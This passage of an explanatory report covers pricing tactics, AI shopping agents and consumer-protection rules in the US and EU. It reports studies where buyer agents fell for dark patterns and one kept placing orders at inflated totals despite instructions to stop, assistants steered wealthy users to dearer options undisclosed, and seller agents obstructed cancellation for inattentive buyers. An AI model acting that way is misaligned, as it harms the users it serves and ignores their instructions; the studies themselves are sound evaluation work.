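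These figures may not hold for current agents. The researchers ran the full set of tests on GPT-4o, which is long out of date, and it had to answer with one word. The prompt asked which product to recommend to a customer but didn't say whether she cared about price.

### Charges that agents let through

Checkout pages are a harder test, because the agent must spot a charge and then act on it. In a typical example from *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), a test shop adds a warranty to the cart when an agent buys a water bottle. Designers call this a dark pattern, meaning a page design that pushes users into choices they didn't intend.

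In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, 600 on websites they generated and 100 on copies of real ones. They compared six AI agents with people. On the generated websites, the dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on the agents 60% to 79% of the time. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks and never got the unwanted result, so the tasks weren't too hard for them.

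The gap was much smaller for what the researchers call sneaking, which covers hidden fees, pre-selected extras and items slipped into the cart:

| Who was shopping | Sneaking worked | False or misleading popularity claims worked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 18% |
| OpenAI o3 | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 94% |

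People resisted sneaking less well than any other kind of dark pattern, and most of the agents did even worse. Only o3 did better than people, and only slightly. The agents' reliance on popularity claims is consistent with the hidden prices that Buecheler and colleagues found for best-seller sentences. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and those that reason longer are more susceptible to dark patterns, although GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in their main comparison.

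Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested something closer to an unnoticed price rise in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*. On their simulated shopping site, the total at checkout was higher than the listed prices implied, by 20% in the example they show. Five models each attempted 45 shopping tasks under seven kinds of deception and two safety prompts, for a total of 630 attempts per model. When briefly warned that websites might not be trustworthy, GPT-5.1 placed the order in 59% of the tasks with an inflated total, more than any other model. A higher rate is worse for the customer, who would pay the inflated total.

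The second safety prompt told the agents to check that the total equalled the item prices plus shipping and taxes, minus discounts, and to stop if it didn't. GPT-5.1 still missed the inflated totals. Shi and colleagues suggest that it prioritized finishing the task over caution.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may do better. Unlike human inattention to price ripples, GPT-5.1's failure can't be explained by the size of the change, because a 20% surcharge is far larger. A few lines of code could add up the cart and block such a purchase, and the developer could give that check to every user at once. Until then, a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on all of them, whereas human shoppers differ in what they overlook.

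### Assistants that choose dearer options for the wealthy

An agent can also read every price correctly and still spend too much. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues ran about 325,000 trials in which they gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users, then asked for recommendations on flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Each model chose five options from a fixed list of 200, so prices were the same for everyone.

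Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Most models could infer wealth from emails, without a profile that stated the user's finances. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a larger gap after opening two emails ($175) than after reading the whole inbox ($91), probably because it opened the two financial emails first.

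A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so recommending pricier flights to wealthy users doesn't by itself show that an agent served them badly. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to these with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, although a $91 flight was available. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. Each average covers five recommendations, so it could be high even if the $91 flight was among them. The models' answers rarely included any mention that they had weighed cost against other factors.

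The user doesn't see the 195 options that the agent passed over, even though no seller was involved and nobody hid a price. She no longer has to watch the shop's prices when she delegates the search, but she now has to check the agent's choices, and she may check those no more carefully than she watched the prices.

Stating a maximum price nearly closed the gap for most of the stronger models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, secret budgets also leaked far less than descriptions of consumers. In both experiments, a number constrained the agent better than a description of the person did. However, all the users were invented, and Priyanshu and colleagues classed each one as either rich or poor, while real inboxes contain more mixed signals. Several of the model families they tested now include newer models.

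### How sellers respond to assistants

If assistants help their users avoid fees, sellers may raise headline prices to compensate, and people without assistants would pay more. This follows from Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, in which unsuspecting guests subsidise informed ones. Huang and Xiao tested this prediction in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), using 30 simulated car-rental markets, each with 200 renters and six sellers. One language model, Qwen3.8-27B, played the renters and their assistants, and another, Gemma-4-31B, played the sellers.

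Renting a car cost about $70 a day, plus two possible charges. The first was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The second was a pre-ticked extra of up to $12, which the renter or an assistant could cancel online before a deadline. Sellers chose their rates and fees, where to display the fees, and whether to make cancellation difficult. After a settling-in period, half the renters got an assistant.

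Renters with assistants spent $13.70 less a day when sellers had to keep their old prices. When sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without assistants paid about 40 cents more a day, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simpler model that didn't use language models had predicted an increase of $3.60.

About $3.70 of the remaining saving had nothing to do with fees. Simulated renters sometimes wasted the day without booking a car and had to pay $120 for taxis, which assistants prevented. Failing to book may be a quirk of the language model rather than something people often do.

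The renters also differed from people in how often they read the terms. They did so on 82.5% of days, whereas field research that Huang and Xiao cite found that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. The renters usually knew about the extra charge but cancelled it in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised the figure to 97%, and one that only gave advice raised it to 93%. So the assistants helped more with procrastination than with inattention. Sellers could undo most of the benefit by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the assisted success rate to at most 13%.

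The outcome for renters without assistants depended heavily on the sellers. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the model playing the sellers, 87% of the new model's pricing decisions included no fees. In markets where sellers relied more on fees, people without assistants tended to lose more when others got assistants.

Huang and Xiao also cite a randomised experiment in an online marketplace, published in 2025, in which a shopping tool showed users the full price, including fees. The tool eliminated most of the overcharge that drip pricing had caused them. This result is more encouraging than those from the tests on deceptive checkout pages, perhaps because the tool only had to show the total.

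### Would an agent find the tactic by itself?

None of these experiments combined a seller free to change prices by a few cents with buyers who might not notice:

| Experiment | The seller agent's task | Could buyers overlook a price change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lei | Earn a profit by negotiating | No, they compared every offer with their limit |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Earn a profit over about 80 rounds | No, they compared full prices every time |
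| Alavi and Nozari | Answer questions about headphones | The list prices never changed |
| Salvi and colleagues | Promote sponsored books, in some groups | The researchers didn't vary prices |
| Huang and Xiao | Set rates, fees and cancellation terms | They could overlook fees, but mostly read them |

The test closest to unnoticed price changes is a variation on the car-rental markets. About one seller in 18 obstructed cancellation when renters read the terms. When Huang and Xiao replaced those renters with simple programs that read nothing, the same kind of seller obstructed it at half the storefronts. Language models can evidently treat inattentive customers worse without being told to. But they chose the obstacles from a menu the researchers supplied, and fees of $12 or $15 aren't price ripples.

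A direct test could use the store from the earlier examples, which sells 1,000 units a week at $4.00 and pays $3.00 for each. The seller agent would set a price every week, see its sales and try to maximise profit. Its instructions would not mention attention, small changes or what other stores do. The researchers would vary only how buyers notice prices. This table shows the profit over ten weeks from three strategies, if inattentive buyers ignore changes of up to 10 cents:

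| Strategy | Buyers notice everything | Buyers compare with the price at which they last reconsidered | Buyers compare with last week's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at $4.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rise once to $4.10 | $9,900 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Rise by 10 cents every week | $6,150 | $6,900 | $15,500 |

Repeated small rises are worthwhile only with the buyers in the last column. A single jump to $5.00 would lose every customer, including these buyers, so the agent would have to discover that small steps work. If it made many small rises for these buyers and few for the others, it would have learned to exploit their inattention. If it made small rises for all three groups, it might just be copying supermarket habits from its training data, which includes a great deal about how shops set prices.

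The result may also depend on how the agent learns. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests learning agents against a rival that cheats on a high shared price. Simple programs that tried every price and trained for three million periods discovered a price war, but only partly. A language model that learned by adjusting its existing behaviour only came to match the rival's price. Likewise, an agent that fails to find small price rises may not have tried enough prices. The test should therefore include a model with instructions only, the same model after training on its profits, and a simple program that tries every price. It should also let weekly sales vary at random, as they do in real stores, because this makes the effect of a few cents much harder to detect.

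Tests with simulated buyers can show whether an agent finds the tactic, but not whether the tactic works on people. Testing that would require participants to shop every week for several months with their own money or a real allowance, with some using a buyer agent that keeps their receipts.

Testing concessions requires a separate experiment with human buyers, because a simulated buyer responds to them only as researchers program it to. Each participant could negotiate to buy an item worth a stated amount, say $50, and keep the difference between that amount and the price. The seller agent would bargain with thousands of participants and learn from its profits. Researchers would compare it with a second agent rewarded only for closing deals, tracking the opening price, the number and size of the concessions, and above all the final price. If the profit-seeking agent began to open higher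 and concede in more and smaller steps, and its buyers paid more as a result, it would have learned the tactic of the seller who made six concessions on a sofa.

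## What the evidence implies for disclosure and audit rules

Most new rules on pricing apply only when a seller uses personal data. They cover a three-cent rise aimed at one shopper, but not the same rise for everyone and probably not randomised price tests. Separate rules cover fees revealed late in a purchase, and the main American one applies to event tickets and short stays, not groceries. Auditors could detect practices that all these rules miss, but they would have to follow individual shoppers over time and add up what they paid.

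### American rules on personal data

Under the policy statement the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026, a seller should disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and using what types of data. This applies wherever shoppers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data. The FTC considers it misleading to tell a customer only that her price is "specially selected". It would probably accept a notice that her price reflects an estimate of her willingness to pay, based on her earlier purchases from the same retailer through the same account.

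The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. It relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC thinks hidden personalisation could meet both tests, because a shopper who doesn't know about it has no reason to look elsewhere. It takes no position on whether a personalised price can be unfair even when the seller discloses it fully.

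The statement was still a proposal in early October, when the law firm Wiley discussed it in *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that investigations are under way.

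New York State has required a notice of surveillance pricing since November 2025. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have banned the practice, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). New Jersey's governor signed its ban in July, and ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls it one of the strongest in the country. Seattle's ban takes effect in September 2027 and covers only grocers with at least 20 stores worldwide.

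New York City's council voted 44–5 in November to ban surveillance pricing in most industries, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The state legislature had passed its own ban in June (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, and on 1 December the state's Business Council was urging a veto (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*).

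### American rules on fees

A separate FTC rule on unfair or deceptive fees took effect in May 2025, but it covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Another law that the FTC enforces requires subscription sellers to disclose all the important terms before taking payment details, and to get the customer's express informed consent before charging her.

Elsewhere, the FTC relies on Section 5. In December 2025 Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle an FTC lawsuit over allegedly deceptive tactics, such as advertising "free delivery" on orders that still carried a service fee. Instacart ended its price tests four days later, but the lawsuit did not concern them. In April 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on fees in online food and grocery delivery, which its fee rule does not cover.

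### European rules

EU law already requires traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, as Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* explains.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add new duties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply one year after the act enters into force.

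EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposed limits on personalised pricing as narrower than the headlines suggest. Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling only if they were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. But the penalties could be far heavier than New York City's, since the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements that it pursued itself.

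Article 10 is broader. It would prohibit any trader, whether or not they used personal data, from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour.

### Small rises for everyone

The table shows how these rules would apply to four practices.

| Rule | Small rises for everyone | Randomised price test | Small changes for one person | Fees or terms added late |
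|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | No | Not as worded | Disclosure | Perhaps, if personalised |
| New York disclosure law | No | Probably not | Notice | Perhaps, if personalised |
| Bans in Maryland and elsewhere | No | Probably not | Banned, sometimes with exceptions for discounts | Perhaps, if personalised |
| US fee rule | No | No | No | Tickets and short stays only |
| EU disclosure duty | No | Probably not | Notice | Perhaps, if personalised |
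| Proposed EU act | Only if the interface deceives | Only if the interface deceives | Banned for known minors and vulnerable people | Banned if the interface deceives or manipulates |

A store that raises the price of coffee from $4.00 to $4.05 for everybody uses no personal data, so the personal-data rules don't apply. The FTC could still argue that the rise is unfair, since American courts accept that a small harm to many people can amount to a substantial injury, but a shopper can avoid this harm by reading the label. The label is also accurate, so it doesn't deceive her.

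A chain that advertises hundreds of price cuts while the basket gets more expensive, as the British chains did, may leave customers with a false impression even if every cut was real. The EU's existing directive, which the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as a general safety net, covers misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. EU sellers that announce a price reduction must also generally show the lowest price they charged in the previous 30 days. This makes it harder to raise a price briefly and then advertise its return to normal as a cut, but it doesn't affect small, unadvertised rises.

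It would be hard to extend disclosure to small price changes. If a store with 20,000 products changed 4.5% of its prices a day, the rate at Schnucks, it would have to announce about 900 changes daily, and few shoppers would read the list. New York's legislators could have tried to make small changes more expensive by restricting digital price tags, but Campbell reports that the tags remained in use. The evidence from Schnucks suggests that restricting them would have made little difference.

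### Randomised tests

The FTC's case for disclosure begins with the expectation that everyone shopping at the same place and time sees the same price. A randomised test violates that expectation just as personalised pricing does. Yet the proposal calls for disclosure only when a price varies with personal data, and none of its seven examples involves a random price. Section 5 doesn't mention personal data, so the FTC could apply the same reasoning to a secret test.

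A company might also fall under a personal-data rule unintentionally. To show a customer the same price on every visit, the software running a price test may use her account number to assign her to a group. New York's law is broad enough for a regulator to argue that an account number counts as customer information. The company could reply that it used the number only to assign groups at random, which reveals nothing about the customer.

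Lawmakers who want to cover random tests could avoid this argument by requiring a seller to disclose whenever it charges different prices for the same product at the same place and time, whatever the reason. But a store that learns from a test that shoppers ignore an extra five cents could still end the test and charge everyone five cents more without disclosing it.

### Changes for one person

The FTC's proposal has no minimum price difference, so it covers a personalised rise of three cents. It also comes closer than the other rules to addressing inattention. The FTC is concerned about data that show whether someone is likely to compare prices, and one of its examples is a ride-hailing company that charges a customer more because she doesn't have a competitor's app on her phone. A grocer that charged inattentive shoppers more would have to tell them so, which would give them a good reason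 to start comparing prices.

New York's notice is less informative. Suppose an app raises one customer's price by two cents a week. She sees the same notice beside $4.00 in the first week and beside $4.14 seven weeks later, so she can't tell from it that her price has gone up.

The bans would stop this, but exceptions for discounts could permit it in another form. New York City's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programmes. The store that charged 800 attentive buyers $4.03 and 200 inattentive buyers $4.15 could charge the same prices by listing the product at $4.15 and giving the 800 a 12-cent loyalty discount.

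Whether that discount is "bona fide" may depend on how many people pay the full price, and here only one buyer in five does. The FTC warns that a seller may deceive a customer who thinks her personalised price is a discount when it is a higher price. *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, includes special offers in its definition of personalised pricing. But a regulator would have to decide what the normal price was, which was also the difficulty with Instacart's crossed-out prices.

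The proposed EU ban would protect few inattentive shoppers. Its wording treats consumers as vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. A shopper who is too busy to check the price of coffee is unlikely to qualify, though the seller would still have to tell her that it had personalised the price.

### Fees and terms added at checkout

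Suppose a grocery assistant recommends a basket for $60 and mentions a mandatory $4.99 service fee only on the last screen. The American fee rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only tickets and lodging. The FTC would have to show that the late fee was deceptive or unfair under Section 5, which would be harder if the customer saw the full total before paying. If the assistant had signed the customer up for a paid membership, the subscription law would apply. Neither the fee rule nor the subscription law would cover a shorter return period.

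The EU's position is stricter. Freshfields' *The EU's Proposed Digital Fairness Act* notes that showing total costs only at the last step may already be a dark pattern, and Article 10 would prohibit manipulative designs generally. Both Article 10 and the American test for deception depend on the likely effect on consumers, not on the seller's intent. If software learns to show fees late because doing so earns more, a regulator would therefore not need to prove that anyone told it to.

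Article 10 refers to designs that deceive consumers, but the checkout pages in DECEPTICON and similar tests deceived buyer agents, and a consumer using such an agent may never see the page. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the proposed act does address AI agents acting on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the act would protect those agents' users.

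### Notices, bans and lost discounts

The FTC argues that shoppers who know about personalised pricing can protect themselves by buying elsewhere, browsing privately or correcting wrong information about themselves. American lenders already have to tell consumers when a credit report has led to a higher price, and consumers can then dispute mistakes in the report. The FTC adds that sellers can keep any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it.

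A notice may also be useful even if most people miss it. In the OECD's Santiago trial, as few as 4% of participants recalled seeing one. At that rate, 400 of a store's 10,000 customers would recall the notice, and any of them could complain to a journalist or a regulator. A buyer agent could read every notice and act on it, if its developer had told it how.

Consumer groups reply that notices leave the work to the shopper. Private browsing does little for someone who must log in to order groceries, and switching stores doesn't help if the next one does the same. The Center for American Progress argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that the FTC should limit harmful uses of personal data and give people real control over how sellers use it. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, proposes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital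 Fairness Act* (2026) ending prices based on tracking or profiling, except for price reductions. Sam Levine, New York City's consumer commissioner, has argued that the state's disclosure law is not enough.

The disclosure trials support the critics on one point, because people could hardly act on a disclosure they had not noticed. The trials support a ban less strongly, since participants overpaid by only about 2%. Public evidence that sellers personalise prices is also limited. New York City's council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, but the audits of grocery apps have not established that anyone used personal data to set prices. New Jersey's law may therefore lower grocery bills by less than its supporters hope.

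Opponents of new rules worry most about discounts. New York's Business Council says the state ban would also curb personalised discounts and savings. The ZipRecruiter study partly supports this. Under personalised pricing, most employers would have paid less than the most profitable single price, though employers as a group would have lost. An exception for discounts protects the buyers who gain, but it also creates the loophole in the coffee example.

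A more practical objection is that compliance is difficult. A national retailer may soon face a required notice in one state, bans with different exceptions in others, and separate rules in Seattle and New York City. Wiley's lawyers note that compliance becomes more complicated now that cities are regulating too. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports is more hopeful, and says companies forced to change their pricing for New York City may decide to change it everywhere. In Europe, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says a year is a short time to redesign so many online interfaces.

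Of these options, the evidence is stronger for rules that change the displayed price than for rules that add a sentence beside it. Including tax on price tags and showing StubHub's fees early both changed what people bought. Neither result helps with ripples, where the full price is already displayed.

### What rules in force have achieved

Much of what regulators can show so far is money recovered. By April 2026, StubHub was refunding $10 million in fees after what the FTC called deceptive ticket pricing. The company's own 2015 experiment had shown how profitable it can be to show fees late in a purchase. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit that Californian prosecutors brought under general consumer law, alleging that its app showed lower prices to customers in the parking lot than to those inside the store. These cases suggest that authorities can act without new laws, but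 they don't show whether buyers now pay less.

Fee laws are easier to evaluate because fees are visible and states adopt the laws at different times. California's SB 478 has required most advertised prices to include mandatory fees since July 2024. Evaluations should measure the full price rather than the fee. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel that could no longer hide its extra charges would add the same amount to its room price. A guest who used to pay both would save nothing, although she could now compare hotels properly.

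A successful disclosure law may reduce sellers' sales and revenue. If StubHub's 2015 result held in reverse, a site that had to show its fees early would lose about 12% of its purchases and 17% of its revenue. The loss could be smaller if all sites had to show full prices, because no rival could look cheaper by hiding its fees.

### What an audit would need

In its current study of nine companies, the FTC can ask a court to compel answers, as James notes. According to Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, the agency wants to assess whether prices vary "from one person to the next". That is the right question for personalised pricing, but a ripple is a change over time. A full audit would need four kinds of evidence:

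| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every offer | Who saw which price, and which data the software used | Anything the seller fails to record |
| Test shoppers at the same moment | Different prices for the same product, and errors in the log | Slow changes, and prices based on long histories |
| Each shopper's price history | Repeated small rises for one person | Whether her total bill rose |
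| Total basket cost, including fees | Whether buyers paid more | Why they paid more |

The log must include offers that nobody accepted. A customer who sees coffee at $4.15 and doesn't buy it won't appear in the sales records, even though the software learns from her refusal. Each entry should contain the time, the product, the price, any crossed-out price, the test group and the customer data the software used. For a checkout assistant, the entry should also show the order of the products, the assistant's wording and when each fee first appeared. The auditor also needs to know the software's objective, because "maximise profit per customer" and "clear food before it expires" can produce similar prices for a while.

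Test shoppers can help distinguish random prices from personalized ones. An auditor could create 40 accounts that always sort products by price and 40 that never do, then have them all look up the same coffee in the same minute. If the store assigns prices at random, the two groups should see the higher price about equally often. By the formula used earlier for price tests, an auditor with 40 accounts of each kind could reliably detect a gap of about 30 percentage points in how often the groups see the higher price. To detect a gap of five points, the auditor would need nearly 1,600 of each.

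New accounts also lack the years of purchases that a seller may use to personalise prices. An auditor with access to the software could instead rerun it on a real customer's record with one detail changed. If the price rises by four cents when the record no longer shows that the customer sorts by price, the software is charging more for inattention to prices, whether or not its designers intended it to.

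On a platform as large as Instacart, an auditor would want only a fraction of the log. To study price histories, the auditor should choose 1% of customers and keep everything they saw. A random 1% of offers would be useless for this purpose, because someone who looked at coffee once a week for six months would have seen about 26 offers, and the sample would include, on average, only 0.26 of them.

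An audit log would be a detailed record of people's shopping, and a rule requiring one could force a cautious seller to keep data it would otherwise delete. Replacing names with random codes and deleting the records after a fixed period would reduce the privacy risk and still allow the audit.

### When 600 small rises and 500 small cuts mean little

Suppose an auditor finds 600 small rises and 500 small cuts in a store's log. The threshold test from the supermarket studies gives

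z = (600 − 500)/√(600 + 500) ≈ 3.0

If rises and cuts were equally likely and independent, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about three times in a thousand. But if head office had made 11 decisions and 100 stores had each copied them, the data should count as only six rises and five cuts, and z would be only 0.3.

Even if every change was a separate decision, the count doesn't show what buyers paid. For that, the auditor needs the change in the cost of a fixed basket:

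ΔB = Σ qᵢ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ) + ΔF

Here qᵢ is the quantity of product i that customers bought before the changes, pᵢ and pᵢ′ are its old and new prices, and ΔF is the change in fees. The quantities stay fixed because customers who switch to cheaper products would otherwise make the price rises look smaller.

In the next table, each change affects a different product, and every product sells ten units a week.

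| Small rises | Small cuts | Large rises | z for small changes | Change in buyers' weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 3¢ | 500 of 3¢ | None | 3.0 | +$30 |
| 600 of 2¢ | 500 of 4¢ | None | 3.0 | −$80 |
| 500 of 3¢ | 600 of 3¢ | 20 of 40¢ | −3.0 | +$50 |

The first two stores get the same result on the test, but customers pay more at one and less at the other. The third has significantly more small cuts than small rises, yet its customers pay more because of 20 large rises. Sales volume also affects the total customers pay. If the products with price cuts at the first store sold 20 units a week instead of ten, its customers would save $120.

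The amounts are also tiny. If the products cost about $4 each, customers of the first store spend about $44,000 a week on them, and the extra $30 is less than 0.1% of that. A new 50-cent fee on 1,000 weekly orders would cost them $500 without changing any shelf prices.

An average can still hide a few people who lose a lot. Suppose the 1,100 changes came from an app, and 110 shoppers had ten each. If everyone faced the same odds, a given shopper's chance of seeing ten rises and no cuts would be (600/1,100)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so the auditor should expect fewer than one such shopper among the 110. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that the rises were not spread by chance.

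Those 20 might all buy coffee, and its price could have gone up for everyone after a bad harvest. The auditor should therefore subtract the price change that other customers saw for the same product in the same week. Any rises that remained would be specific to these shoppers. The log should show which data the software used to choose them.
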